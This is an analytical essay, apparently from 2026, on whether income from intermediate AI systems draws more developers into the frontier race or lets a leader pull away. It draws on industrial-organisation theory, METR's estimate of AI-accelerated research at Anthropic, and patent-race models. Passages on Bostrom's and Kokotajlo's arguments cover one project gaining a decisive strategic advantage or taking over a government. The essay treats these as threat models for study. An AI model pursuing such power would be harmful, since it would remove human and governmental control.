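But fierce price competition can reduce the number of firms. Under Bertrand competition, a firm with a rival never recovers its fixed costs. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) proves that under these conditions, if AI providers can all develop the same technology at the same cost, and that cost is above zero, at most one of them enters. Suppose development costs $1 billion and a monopolist would earn $5 billion before paying for it. The first provider to enter makes $4 billion. A second would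 push the price down to the running cost and lose its whole $1 billion, so it stays out. Symeonidis found a similar effect in British manufacturing, where tougher price competition increased concentration.

The AI market had more than one firm, so either the models differed more than the leaderboard suggested or the developers were accepting losses in the hope of later profits. Korinek and Vipra favour the second explanation. They compare AI with the early years of online platforms, when many firms lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn large profits. On this reading, the large number of competitors in 2024 was temporary, and the market would become more concentrated.

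There was little sign of that concentration by early 2026. Du estimates that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The market grew enormously over the same period. This is consistent with Sutton's theory, which sets a lower limit on concentration and allows a market to start well above it. An HHI of 2,086 corresponds to about 4.8 equal firms, which is within the range of the examples above and still highly concentrated by American standards. The theory would be hard to defend if the index kept falling towards zero while developers' spending on quality kept rising.

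### Tipping and control of inputs

Korinek and Vipra also describe a more extreme possibility, that the market *tips*, meaning that one firm's advantage keeps growing until it dominates. They compare AI with online platforms on four forces that can cause this. Economies of scale and scope are strong in both. *Network effects*, which make a service more valuable as more people join it, are much weaker in AI, because one person's chatbot does not improve much when a friend signs up. Data from users can improve a model, which attracts more users, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of better models. User data can even help a follower catch up if each additional batch is worth less than the one before. Finally, customers are slow to switch, which protects whichever firm is ahead.

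The case for the market tipping to a single winner is therefore weaker than the case for a small group of large firms. High fixed costs limit how many developers can survive, but a single winner would also need an advantage that grows with its lead. The most important candidate is the leader's use of its own models in research.

Suppliers can also reduce the number of independent developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia held 98 per cent of the market for graphics chips in data centres. Google designs its own AI chips, and Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while building competing models. A company that sells computing power and also develops AI could refuse to supply its rivals or charge them more. It could also put them at a disadvantage by favouring its own model in its email or office software.

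Integration can also lower prices for customers, because a developer that makes its own chips does not pay another company's profit margin on them. It may also have kept more developers in the race, because cloud companies have invested in some that could not have paid for frontier training alone. But Korinek and Vipra worry that when developers depend on the same few suppliers, counting them overstates how independent they are.

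### Buyers who want different things

The main reply to Sutton's argument, which he considered himself in *Technology and Market Structure*, is that customers may not all want the same kind of quality. In some industries, research on one product does little to improve the others. Flow meters, which measure liquid or gas moving through a pipe, use several technologies for different purposes. A firm that spends heavily on one type cannot take over the rest, so an industry can be research-intensive and still have many firms.

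Differences in what customers will pay can have a similar effect. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* models a market where customers agree on which product is best, as in Shaked and Sutton's model, but differ much more in how much they will pay for it. The number of firms then grows with the size of the market.

AI models already sell at separate price levels. Du found that prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Prices halved about every 13 months among the cheapest models but did not fall steadily among the most expensive. Many customers evidently accept a weaker model to save money, and a company can serve them without matching the leaders' spending.

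This helps explain why there are many AI companies, but not how many can stay at the frontier. More developers could stay there only if customers disagreed about which of the most capable models is best, for example if they preferred one for law and another for chemistry. Economies of scope make this less likely, because a developer can serve both groups with much the same training run.

### Whether cheaper methods lower the barrier

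A second reply is that better methods reduce the fixed cost. Du contrasts the $340 million for GPT-4.5 with $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, a 63-fold difference. Chinese and American developers paid about the same per unit of computation, but DeepSeek-V3 used less than a hundredth as many computations, which Du attributes to a design that activates only a small part of the model for each token. The comparison overstates the saving, since GPT-4.5 was deliberately very large and the two models were not equally good at everything. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 showed that a developer could build a competitive model for far less than the largest companies were spending.

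In Sutton's model, however, cheaper methods do not allow the market to support more firms if every firm has them. The cost of reaching quality *u* is *A* × *u*^*β*, and *A* does not appear in the equation for the number of firms. If a new method halves *A*, each firm still spends *S*/*N*² and uses the saving to build a better product. AI developers have behaved in much this way. Training methods improved rapidly in the years when frontier training costs were rising fastest.

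Cheaper methods would increase the number of frontier developers if a newcomer discovered them first and kept them secret for a while. They would also do so if customers stopped paying for further improvements, because the leaders would then have less reason to spend the money they saved on a better model, so newcomers could catch up.

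## The view that useful steps let the leader pull away

A developer can sell an intermediate system and also use it in its own research. A good coding model helps the developer's staff build the next model sooner, and the next model may help them even more. If this help is worth more than the sales, the developer with the best model gains the most from each step and could keep widening its lead.

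### How long past leads lasted

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought this depended largely on how long a lead the top project had over the next one, compared with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

To judge how large a lead might be, he compiled a table of when different countries acquired strategically important technologies. The runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, carried out a thermonuclear test nine months after the first American one. The United States put a satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik. It sent a man into space, though not into orbit, 23 days after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

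If AI goes from human ability to superintelligence within days, a rival three months behind will not have started when the leader finishes. If the transition takes decades, many projects will go through it together. Bostrom also worked through a case in between, in which the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine months a project reaches a crossover point, beyond which the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and three months later it has a superintelligence. The time lag stays at six months, but when the leader finishes in month 12, the follower is still three months short of the crossover and depends mainly on human researchers.

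Bostrom's table is limited evidence about AI companies. It covers government programmes, most of them military, whose technologies did little to speed up research on their successors. A hydrogen bomb, for example, doesn't help anyone design a better bomb. The table therefore suggests how large an initial lead might be, but not whether the lead would grow.

A decisive strategic advantage is also far more than a developer needs to eliminate its competitors. A company could win nearly all the customers without being able to defy a government. Other developers drop out of the frontier once the leader is so far ahead that they can't recover the cost of keeping up.

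### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Bostrom's argument is most persuasive if progress is sudden. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could have the same result. His premise was Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo compared military power across time using chess's Elo rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough for world domination then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything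 moves 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy and said he was no historian.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader has 100 private ones and its nearest rival has 50. The leader can use 1,100 and the rival 1,050. The rest of the world may produce far more discoveries in total, but no project can use more of them than the leader. If projects with more discoveries to build on find new ones faster, the leader's private stock grows fastest.

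The model works only if the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, and noted that the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. He also thought a leading project could go about five years without selling its discoveries, because investors or a parent company would cover its losses, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that gradual progress would give one project the means to take over the world.

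In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 90 more ideas than its rival is three years ahead if the rival finds 30 ideas a year. If the rival's pace rises to 300 a year, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

He compared two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead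 into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The correction weakens the argument most where research is spread over many organisations. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones, and imagined a company taking over a government through lobbying.

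### When the lag itself grows

The same distinction applies to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If one developer stays three months behind another, the capability gap between them is 3.75 points when both gain 15 points a year, but 15 points when both gain 60 points a year.

The result during an acceleration depends on when the follower speeds up. In the table, both developers start out gaining 15 points a year, with the follower three months behind. The leader's pace then jumps to 60 points a year, and the table shows where both stand a year later, including the follower's lag in reaching the leader's newest level.

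| When the follower's pace also jumps to 60 | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader's | 3.75 points | about 3 weeks |
| Three months later, at the level where the leader's pace jumped | 15 points | 3 months |
| Never | 48.75 points | 39 months |

The top row describes a follower that buys the leader's new research tools on the day the leader starts using them. The middle row describes one that must build equally good tools itself, as with Kokotajlo's pair of identical cars. AI that speeds up AI research therefore lengthens the lag only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, even though its models at each level are as good as the leader's were.

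Secrecy could let the leader pull away. Followers have so far learned a good deal from papers, former employees and the outputs of released models. Suppose the leader takes six months to make an advance, and a follower takes six months to match it with this help but nine without it. If the leader cuts off this information, its lead grows by three months with each such advance. The leader can still use everyone else's published research.

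A difference in computing power could do the same. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggested that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Kokotajlo expected that a developer known to be ahead would also attract investment more easily, and could spend it on more chips.

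Some advantages are hard to copy even when everyone knows about them. Talented researchers may prefer to work for the leader, which then makes discoveries that its rivals miss. A large company can also lobby for regulations that are harder for newcomers to meet.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

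METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Its chart, reproduced in a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026), shows growth rising from about 15 to about 29 points a year. For a developer three months behind the leader, that would widen the capability gap from 3.75 to 7.25 points.

The increase is 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Other assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

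METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part a year earlier. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

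METR's estimate is good evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence about the cause. It does not establish that Anthropic is pulling away, because METR did not examine other developers in the same way. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

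Progress can also speed up across the whole field for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90 per cent faster from April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

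The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's findings to revise its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even with its most aggressive model, the group had estimated less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

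All of the update's contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates:

- extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027;
- extending the growth in productivity that staff report gives mid-2028;
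- their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold effect, gives February 2027.

The group published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. Its forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, so they don't independently support it. They do suggest how much a short lag could matter. If the leader reaches this level in September and its rival in December, then for three months only the leader can run research without human researchers. But the group thinks China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the finished model, which might suddenly eliminate the lag.

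Epoch AI studied the code that 41 core contributors at OpenAI added to the public repository for Codex. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code estimated at more than 24 hours of unaided work on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

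Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Long contributions are also not always valuable. Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Codex study also covers a product rather than model training, so it is better evidence of faster engineering than of faster research.

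### Keeping the best model off the market

When a developer sells access to its best model, rivals can use it to write code and run experiments, and they can train their own models on its answers. Even the launch announcement helps them, because it proves that a certain level of ability is possible. A developer that keeps the model to itself denies rivals these benefits. It can also do more research, using the chips that would otherwise have served customers.

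Suppose a follower relies on a released model's answers and can match that model three months after its release. The follower is three months behind if the leader releases each model as soon as its staff start using it, and seven months behind if the leader waits four months, even though the follower works just as fast in both cases. The delay sets back followers that rely on their own research much less.

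Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" once AI began to speed up innovation, still using public research but keeping their own discoveries secret. Some of this has happened. METR dates each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which can be well before its release, and some models in its data never went on sale. Mowshowitz argues that the evidence for a lasting acceleration depends on these internal models, since a single jump in early 2026 could explain the results from the public ones.

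Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are an example of secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers can't check that explanation, but it implies that Anthropic believes it has methods its competitors lack and could copy.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far apart developers are. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version described a factor of two as plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the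 company's early warning threshold.

A developer that withholds a model loses income that could have paid for more chips, and rivals that sell their best models may outspend it. One compromise is to sell the previous model and use the newest one in-house. The developer then still earns money from intermediate systems, but outsiders never see the most useful model, so that model can't attract new competitors in the way the first view predicts.

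### Whether computing power limits the leader

Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Cotra (2026) estimated how much smaller in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. If better methods supply half of normal progress and the growth of computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If they supply two-thirds, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which gives

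pace of new methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, researchers must then work nine times as fast to find methods three times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra concludes that research labour probably has to become about ten times as fast to double overall progress, though the figure could be much higher or lower. In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

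Such polls are weak evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, but Todd thought 1.6-fold was closer to the truth. Under Cotra's assumptions, a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress by only 13 to 18 per cent.

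Anthropic estimated at the time that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that researchers working 40 times as fast would do much more than double it. The disagreement is about how well extra thought can replace experiments. If it can't, the leader's acceleration will soon level off.

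A shortage of computing power would slow the leader, but it would not necessarily help followers. In Cotra's formula, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips for experiments finds new methods half as fast, even if its researchers are just as productive. Developers with similar numbers of chips could stay close together while everyone else fell behind, leaving a few rich companies at the frontier, much as in the second view.

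### Whether followers soon get the same tools

A leader's advantage in research lasts only until its rivals have equally good tools. If they can buy the leader's tools, they wait only until the leader releases what it already uses internally. If they have to build their own, the wait is as long as their lag behind the leader. They then speed up as the leader did, so the lag stays constant unless secrecy, a lack of chips or something else slows them down. A follower can even narrow the gap if the tools on sale are better than any it could build, because it then works faster than the leader did at the same level.

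The leader's best chance is therefore to reach something that ends the race before the others arrive, as in Bostrom's example. Otherwise, it must keep its rivals progressing more slowly than it did at each level. Anthropic had not managed this with its released models by September 2026. After almost a year of faster progress, its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166. These scores don't cover any models the companies had not released.

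## What mathematical models of races say about prizes along the way

A simple model of entry can produce any of the three views, depending on the numbers. Suppose *n* identical teams race for a prize worth *V*, which here stands for a finished AGI. Each team pays a fixed cost *F* to enter and earns *v* from intermediate products whether or not it wins. It then chooses how much more to spend on the race, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the teams' race spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. If a team spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

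*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x* + *v* − *F*

A profit-seeking team keeps spending as long as an extra dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. When all the teams do this, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Its expected share of the prize is *V*/*n*, so it keeps *V*/*n*² after its race spending. More teams enter until that amount plus *v* only just covers *F*, which gives

*n* = √(*V* / (*F* − *v*))

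Suppose the final prize *V* is 100 and the entry cost *F* is 4. If teams earn nothing before the end of the race, five enter. Each spends 16 on the race and expects to win 20, which leaves 4 to cover the entry cost. If intermediate products earn each team 3, ten teams enter. This example illustrates the view that useful intermediate systems attract many developers.

Now suppose that rivalry for customers raises the entry cost to 25 and product income to 9. The formula gives 2.5, so only two teams can enter without a loss. Product income has tripled, but the entry cost it leaves uncovered has risen from 1 to 16. A third team could enter only if product income reached about 14. This example fits the view that useful intermediate systems help fund a race that only a few teams can afford. Sutton's theory explains why the entry cost, *F*, might rise along with sales.

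The view that the leader pulls away depends on the teams being unequal. Suppose one of the two remaining teams uses its own AI systems in research and gets twice as much progress from each dollar. Its chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds, and it expects to keep 44 after its race spending. Its rival expects to keep 11 instead of 25. Product income of 9 raises the rival's total to 20, which is less than the entry cost of 25, so it would not enter, though it would stay in if it had already paid that cost.

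### A race that only the strongest team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a different result about intermediate prizes. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2020, gives team *i* the following chance of winning against team *j*:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ)

Here *x* is a team's research effort, *a* is the highest chance of success that its technology allows, and *b* measures how difficult the research is for the team. If *b* is above zero, a team may fail even without a rival, and possibly nobody builds AGI. The final prize is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs *c*.

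These teams do not maximise profit. Each one maximises its chance of winning, on condition that it doesn't expect to lose money, so it keeps spending until it only just breaks even. A team without a rival therefore chooses an effort of

*ρ* = *a* / *c* − *b*

Naudé and Dimitri call *ρ* the team's competition coefficient. If a rival is competing, the team's effort equals *ρ* minus the rival's effort, and the team stays out if the rival's effort is at least *ρ*.

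Under their Proposition 1, the team with the higher coefficient races alone, provided the coefficient is above zero. Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion, a unit of effort costs $1 billion, and *b* is 1 for both teams. One team could have at most a 50 per cent chance of success and the other at most 40 per cent, so their coefficients are 4 and 3. The stronger team spends $4 billion for a 40 per cent chance of winning $10 billion, so it breaks even. Against that much spending, the weaker team would get back less than 80 cents for every dollar it spent, so it spends nothing.

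Corollary 1 extends the result to any number of teams. Only teams with the highest coefficient can take part, and they may divide the effort in any way, even with one team doing all of it. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, and they thought that the existence of about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018 supported this. That support is weak, because the model predicts one team unless several have exactly the same coefficient, and six real organisations are unlikely to be so evenly matched.

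They then add an intermediate prize for a team that makes an advanced system but falls short of AGI. It is worth a fraction *α* of the final prize. A team's chance of getting only this prize has the same form as its chance of winning, with *d* in place of *a*. The coefficient becomes

*ρ*′ = (*a* + *αd*) / *c* − *b*

If the intermediate prize in the example is worth $4 billion and *d* is 50 per cent for both teams, the coefficients rise from 4 and 3 to 6 and 5. The stronger team now spends $6 billion, and its chance of building AGI rises from 40 to about 43 per cent. The weaker team still stays out of the race. A different intermediate prize might favour a team that is better at making products, but that team would then race alone.

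The paper's prose doesn't match this result. When they introduce the model, Naudé and Dimitri write that there will be more competitors if an intermediate result is possible. Later they recommend that governments pay for such results, partly because this may reduce the number of teams that can afford to take part. In their equations, the prize neither raises nor lowers the number of competitors unless it creates or breaks an exact tie.

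### What changes when teams want a profit

The result that only one team races depends on the teams' goals. In Proposition 2 of the same paper, the stronger team maximises profit while the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning. Without the intermediate prize, the stronger team would spend only about $1.2 billion if it were alone, because spending more would cost more than it added to the team's expected winnings. This is low enough for the weaker team to enter too, and when both compete, the weaker team spends $2.2 billion and the stronger team $0.8 billion.

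If both teams in the example maximise profit, the stronger team spends about $1.2 billion and the weaker about $0.8 billion. A third profit-seeking team whose chance of success could never exceed 25 per cent would stay out, because its first dollar of spending would bring in only about 84 cents. With the $4 billion intermediate prize and the same *d* for everyone, the first two teams raise their spending to about $1.7 billion and $1.3 billion, but the third team now enters because its first dollar would bring in $1.12.

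The same prize therefore adds a competitor if the teams want profit, but not if they want to win at any price they can cover. AI developers may fall somewhere between these two aims. A company that spends everything it can raise to be first behaves like Naudé and Dimitri's teams, while one whose investors insist on a return behaves more like the profit-seeking teams in the entry formula.

### How a small lead can end a race

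Teams in these models choose their spending once. In a real race they can watch one another and adjust, and economists have studied this mainly through patent races. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, analysed a race between two players for an indivisible prize. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour, if at all, only in the first stage of the race.

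In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed how a tiny lead can drive a rival out of the race. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery on any day depends on how long it has been researching. Early research costs more than it is expected to bring in right away, so it is an investment. One firm working alone would make a profit, but two firms that both kept going would lose money.

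Suppose one firm starts a day earlier. If both keep working, the earlier firm will be the first to gain enough experience that it would continue whatever its rival did. The later firm would then expect to lose money and drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm never starts, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

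The result depends on a two-firm race being unprofitable. Research in this model earns nothing before the patent. If intermediate products earned both firms enough to make a two-firm race profitable, the follower would have no reason to leave, however small its chance of overtaking. If customers bought only the leader's product, the income would not help the follower.

A follower may also stay in the race if it can *leapfrog* the leader, which means getting ahead during the race rather than winning from behind by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage immediately becomes the leader, and the other firm may then drop out. Both firms may therefore compete hard for the preliminary invention even though it brings in no money. This suggests that having several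 steps can itself attract competitors to a race, apart from what each step earns.

Secrecy can have a similar effect. In another of their models, each firm learns what its rival did one period late. A firm can advance one step in a period or pay more than twice as much to advance two. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, but a follower one step behind may try to catch up before the leader notices.

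Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, a slow move costs $5 million and a fast one $12 million. The leader is one step from the end and the follower two. If the leader always moved slowly, the follower would move fast and get half the patent's value on average. If the leader always moved fast, the follower would give up, and the leader would be wasting money on speed. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random, with the leader moving fast 76 per cent of the time and the follower giving up 86 per cent of the time.

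The sooner rivals learn of each other's progress, the closer a follower must be to the leader to stay in the race. As the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower drop out. Product launches shorten the delay by showing rivals how far a developer has got. By this reasoning, a developer should reveal its lead if it wants to discourage a follower, but hide it if it wants to prevent copying.

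### Whether the leader works harder than the follower

Even if both firms stay in the race, the gap between them may change. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research and both firms intensify their efforts if the follower catches up. So the leader in such a race should draw further ahead on average, although luck can reverse the order.

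Income along the way may strengthen or reverse this tendency. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) models two firms whose profits depend on the gap between them. In this model, the market tends to move towards whichever state gives the firms the greater combined payoff (their profits minus the cost of their efforts).

In a simple example that ignores the cost of effort, two firms each earn 3 a year when they are level. If one is two steps ahead, it earns 9 and the other earns nothing. When the leader is one step ahead, the next success will either widen the gap to two steps or close it. The leader has 6 at stake, the difference between 9 and 3, while the follower has 3, the difference between 3 and nothing. The leader therefore tries harder, and the gap tends to widen.

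If the firm two steps ahead earned only 4 and its rival still earned 1, the leader would lose 1 if the firms drew level, and the follower would gain 2. The gap would then tend to close. In this case, combined profit is 5, compared with 6 when the firms are level. When the leader takes everything, combined profit is 9. For AI developers, much depends on whether customers abandon the second-best model. If they do, equal developers compete away their profits and a large lead is very valuable. If many customers are content with a weaker or cheaper model, the leader gains less by moving ahead.

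The cost of effort complicates this rule. A firm that gets far enough ahead or behind may be able to reduce its effort, which also affects where the firms end up. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found that expectations about the gap and the firms' efforts could reinforce each other, so that in some equilibria the follower worked harder even though every other influence favoured the leader.

### When every step earns money

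A patent race ends when somebody wins. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models a race without an end, which is closer to a market in which developers keep releasing better systems. Each industry has two firms. Every advance lowers a firm's costs, which immediately raises its profit. A follower can't leapfrog the leader and has to draw level first.

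Followers stay in this race because there is always another step to compete for. Firms do the most research when they are level. Each then earns little because its rival can match it, so moving ahead would raise its profit a lot. A firm already well ahead has less to gain from another step.

In the model, a follower can catch up through its own research or through *imitation*, which happens at some average rate without any effort. In the simplest version, a firm can lead by at most one step, and the leader stops doing research until its rival catches up.

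The table applies this version's equations to firms with identical products, so firms that are level earn nothing and a leader takes all the profit. It assumes that future income loses 3 per cent of its value a year, that a one-in-ten annual chance of success costs 5 per cent of the leader's annual profit, and that doubling that chance costs four times as much.

| Average time for imitation alone to close the gap | Share of time the firms are level | Average time between advances at the frontier |
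|---|---|---|
| Imitation never closes it | 16% | 7.3 years |
| 5 years | 33% | 5.5 years |
| 6 months | 95% | 10.8 years |

A little imitation speeds up progress because it brings the firms level more often, and both then try to move ahead. Very fast imitation keeps them together but slows progress, since neither can profit from an advance for long. This supports the earlier point that copying has to be cheap but not too fast to keep several developers at the frontier.

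The full model favors followers by assuming that a single success brings them level with the leader, however far behind they are. When Aghion and colleagues instead made large gaps harder to close, leaders did more research, followers did less, and the firms were level less often. In AI, larger gaps might be harder to close if the leader's own systems speed up its research or if a follower loses the staff and customers it needs.

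The model doesn't predict how many firms will enter, because Aghion and colleagues fix the number at two. They suggest that allowing entry would strengthen the effects of competition, but they don't model it. Their results are therefore evidence about how profitable steps affect the distance between existing developers.

### What a visible success tells everyone else

An intermediate prize can also change what competitors believe. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies a contest with two competitors and two stages, in which the first stage may turn out to be impossible. News that one competitor has completed the first stage encourages the other to keep working by showing that the stage is possible, but also discourages it by showing that it has fallen behind.

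In an example based on their set-up, two teams work full time and initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the first stage is possible. If it is, each stage takes a team a year on average, with success equally likely at any moment. After a year, one team has not completed the first stage and knows only that nobody has won the contest. It should now put the chance that the first stage is possible at 21 per cent, and its own chance of winning at 8 per cent.

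The team then learns that its rival has completed the first stage. It now knows the stage is possible, so its chance of winning rises to 25 per cent even though it is behind. If both teams had known from the start that the first stage was possible, the team would have put its chance of winning at 37.5 per cent before the news. The news would have lowered that chance to 25 per cent and given the team a reason to quit.

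Bimpikis and colleagues argue that intermediate awards are useful partly because they spread information about competitors' progress. Their example is the Netflix Prize, which rewarded a 10 per cent improvement in the company's film recommendations and offered a first progress prize for a 1 per cent improvement. A team that claims an intermediate award reveals its progress to the organiser, who then announces it to the other teams. The organiser may do better to delay the announcement so that teams that are behind aren't discouraged too soon.

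Outsiders can likewise learn from an AI product on sale that its method works and how far behind they are. When few people believe that a method will work, a successful product should draw in new developers. Once everyone accepts that it works, followers mainly learn from the next product how far behind they are. Useful intermediate systems might therefore attract entrants early in a technology's development and discourage them later, even if the income from each system stayed the same. The model doesn't test this, since it starts with two competitors and nobody else can join.

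### The assumptions that decide how many teams enter

Many race models can't be used to study whether intermediate income attracts entrants, because they fix the number of teams in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is one of the first models of an AI race and takes this approach. As Naudé and Dimitri describe it, each team receives a random level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest ability minus safety precautions wins. The paper compares the risk of disaster with two teams and with five. In its model, having too many teams can start a race to the bottom on safety. The model has no entry cost and no income from products, so it helps explain why the number of teams matters but not what determines it.

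Where teams can choose whether to enter, the most important assumption is how product income changes as they arrive. The first example had room for ten teams because each of them earned 3. Suppose instead that customers spend a total of 30 on intermediate products and the firms compete for them as in the Cournot model described earlier. Each of *n* firms then earns 30/*n*² from products, and the number of teams is

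*n* = √((100 + 30) / 4) ≈ 5.7

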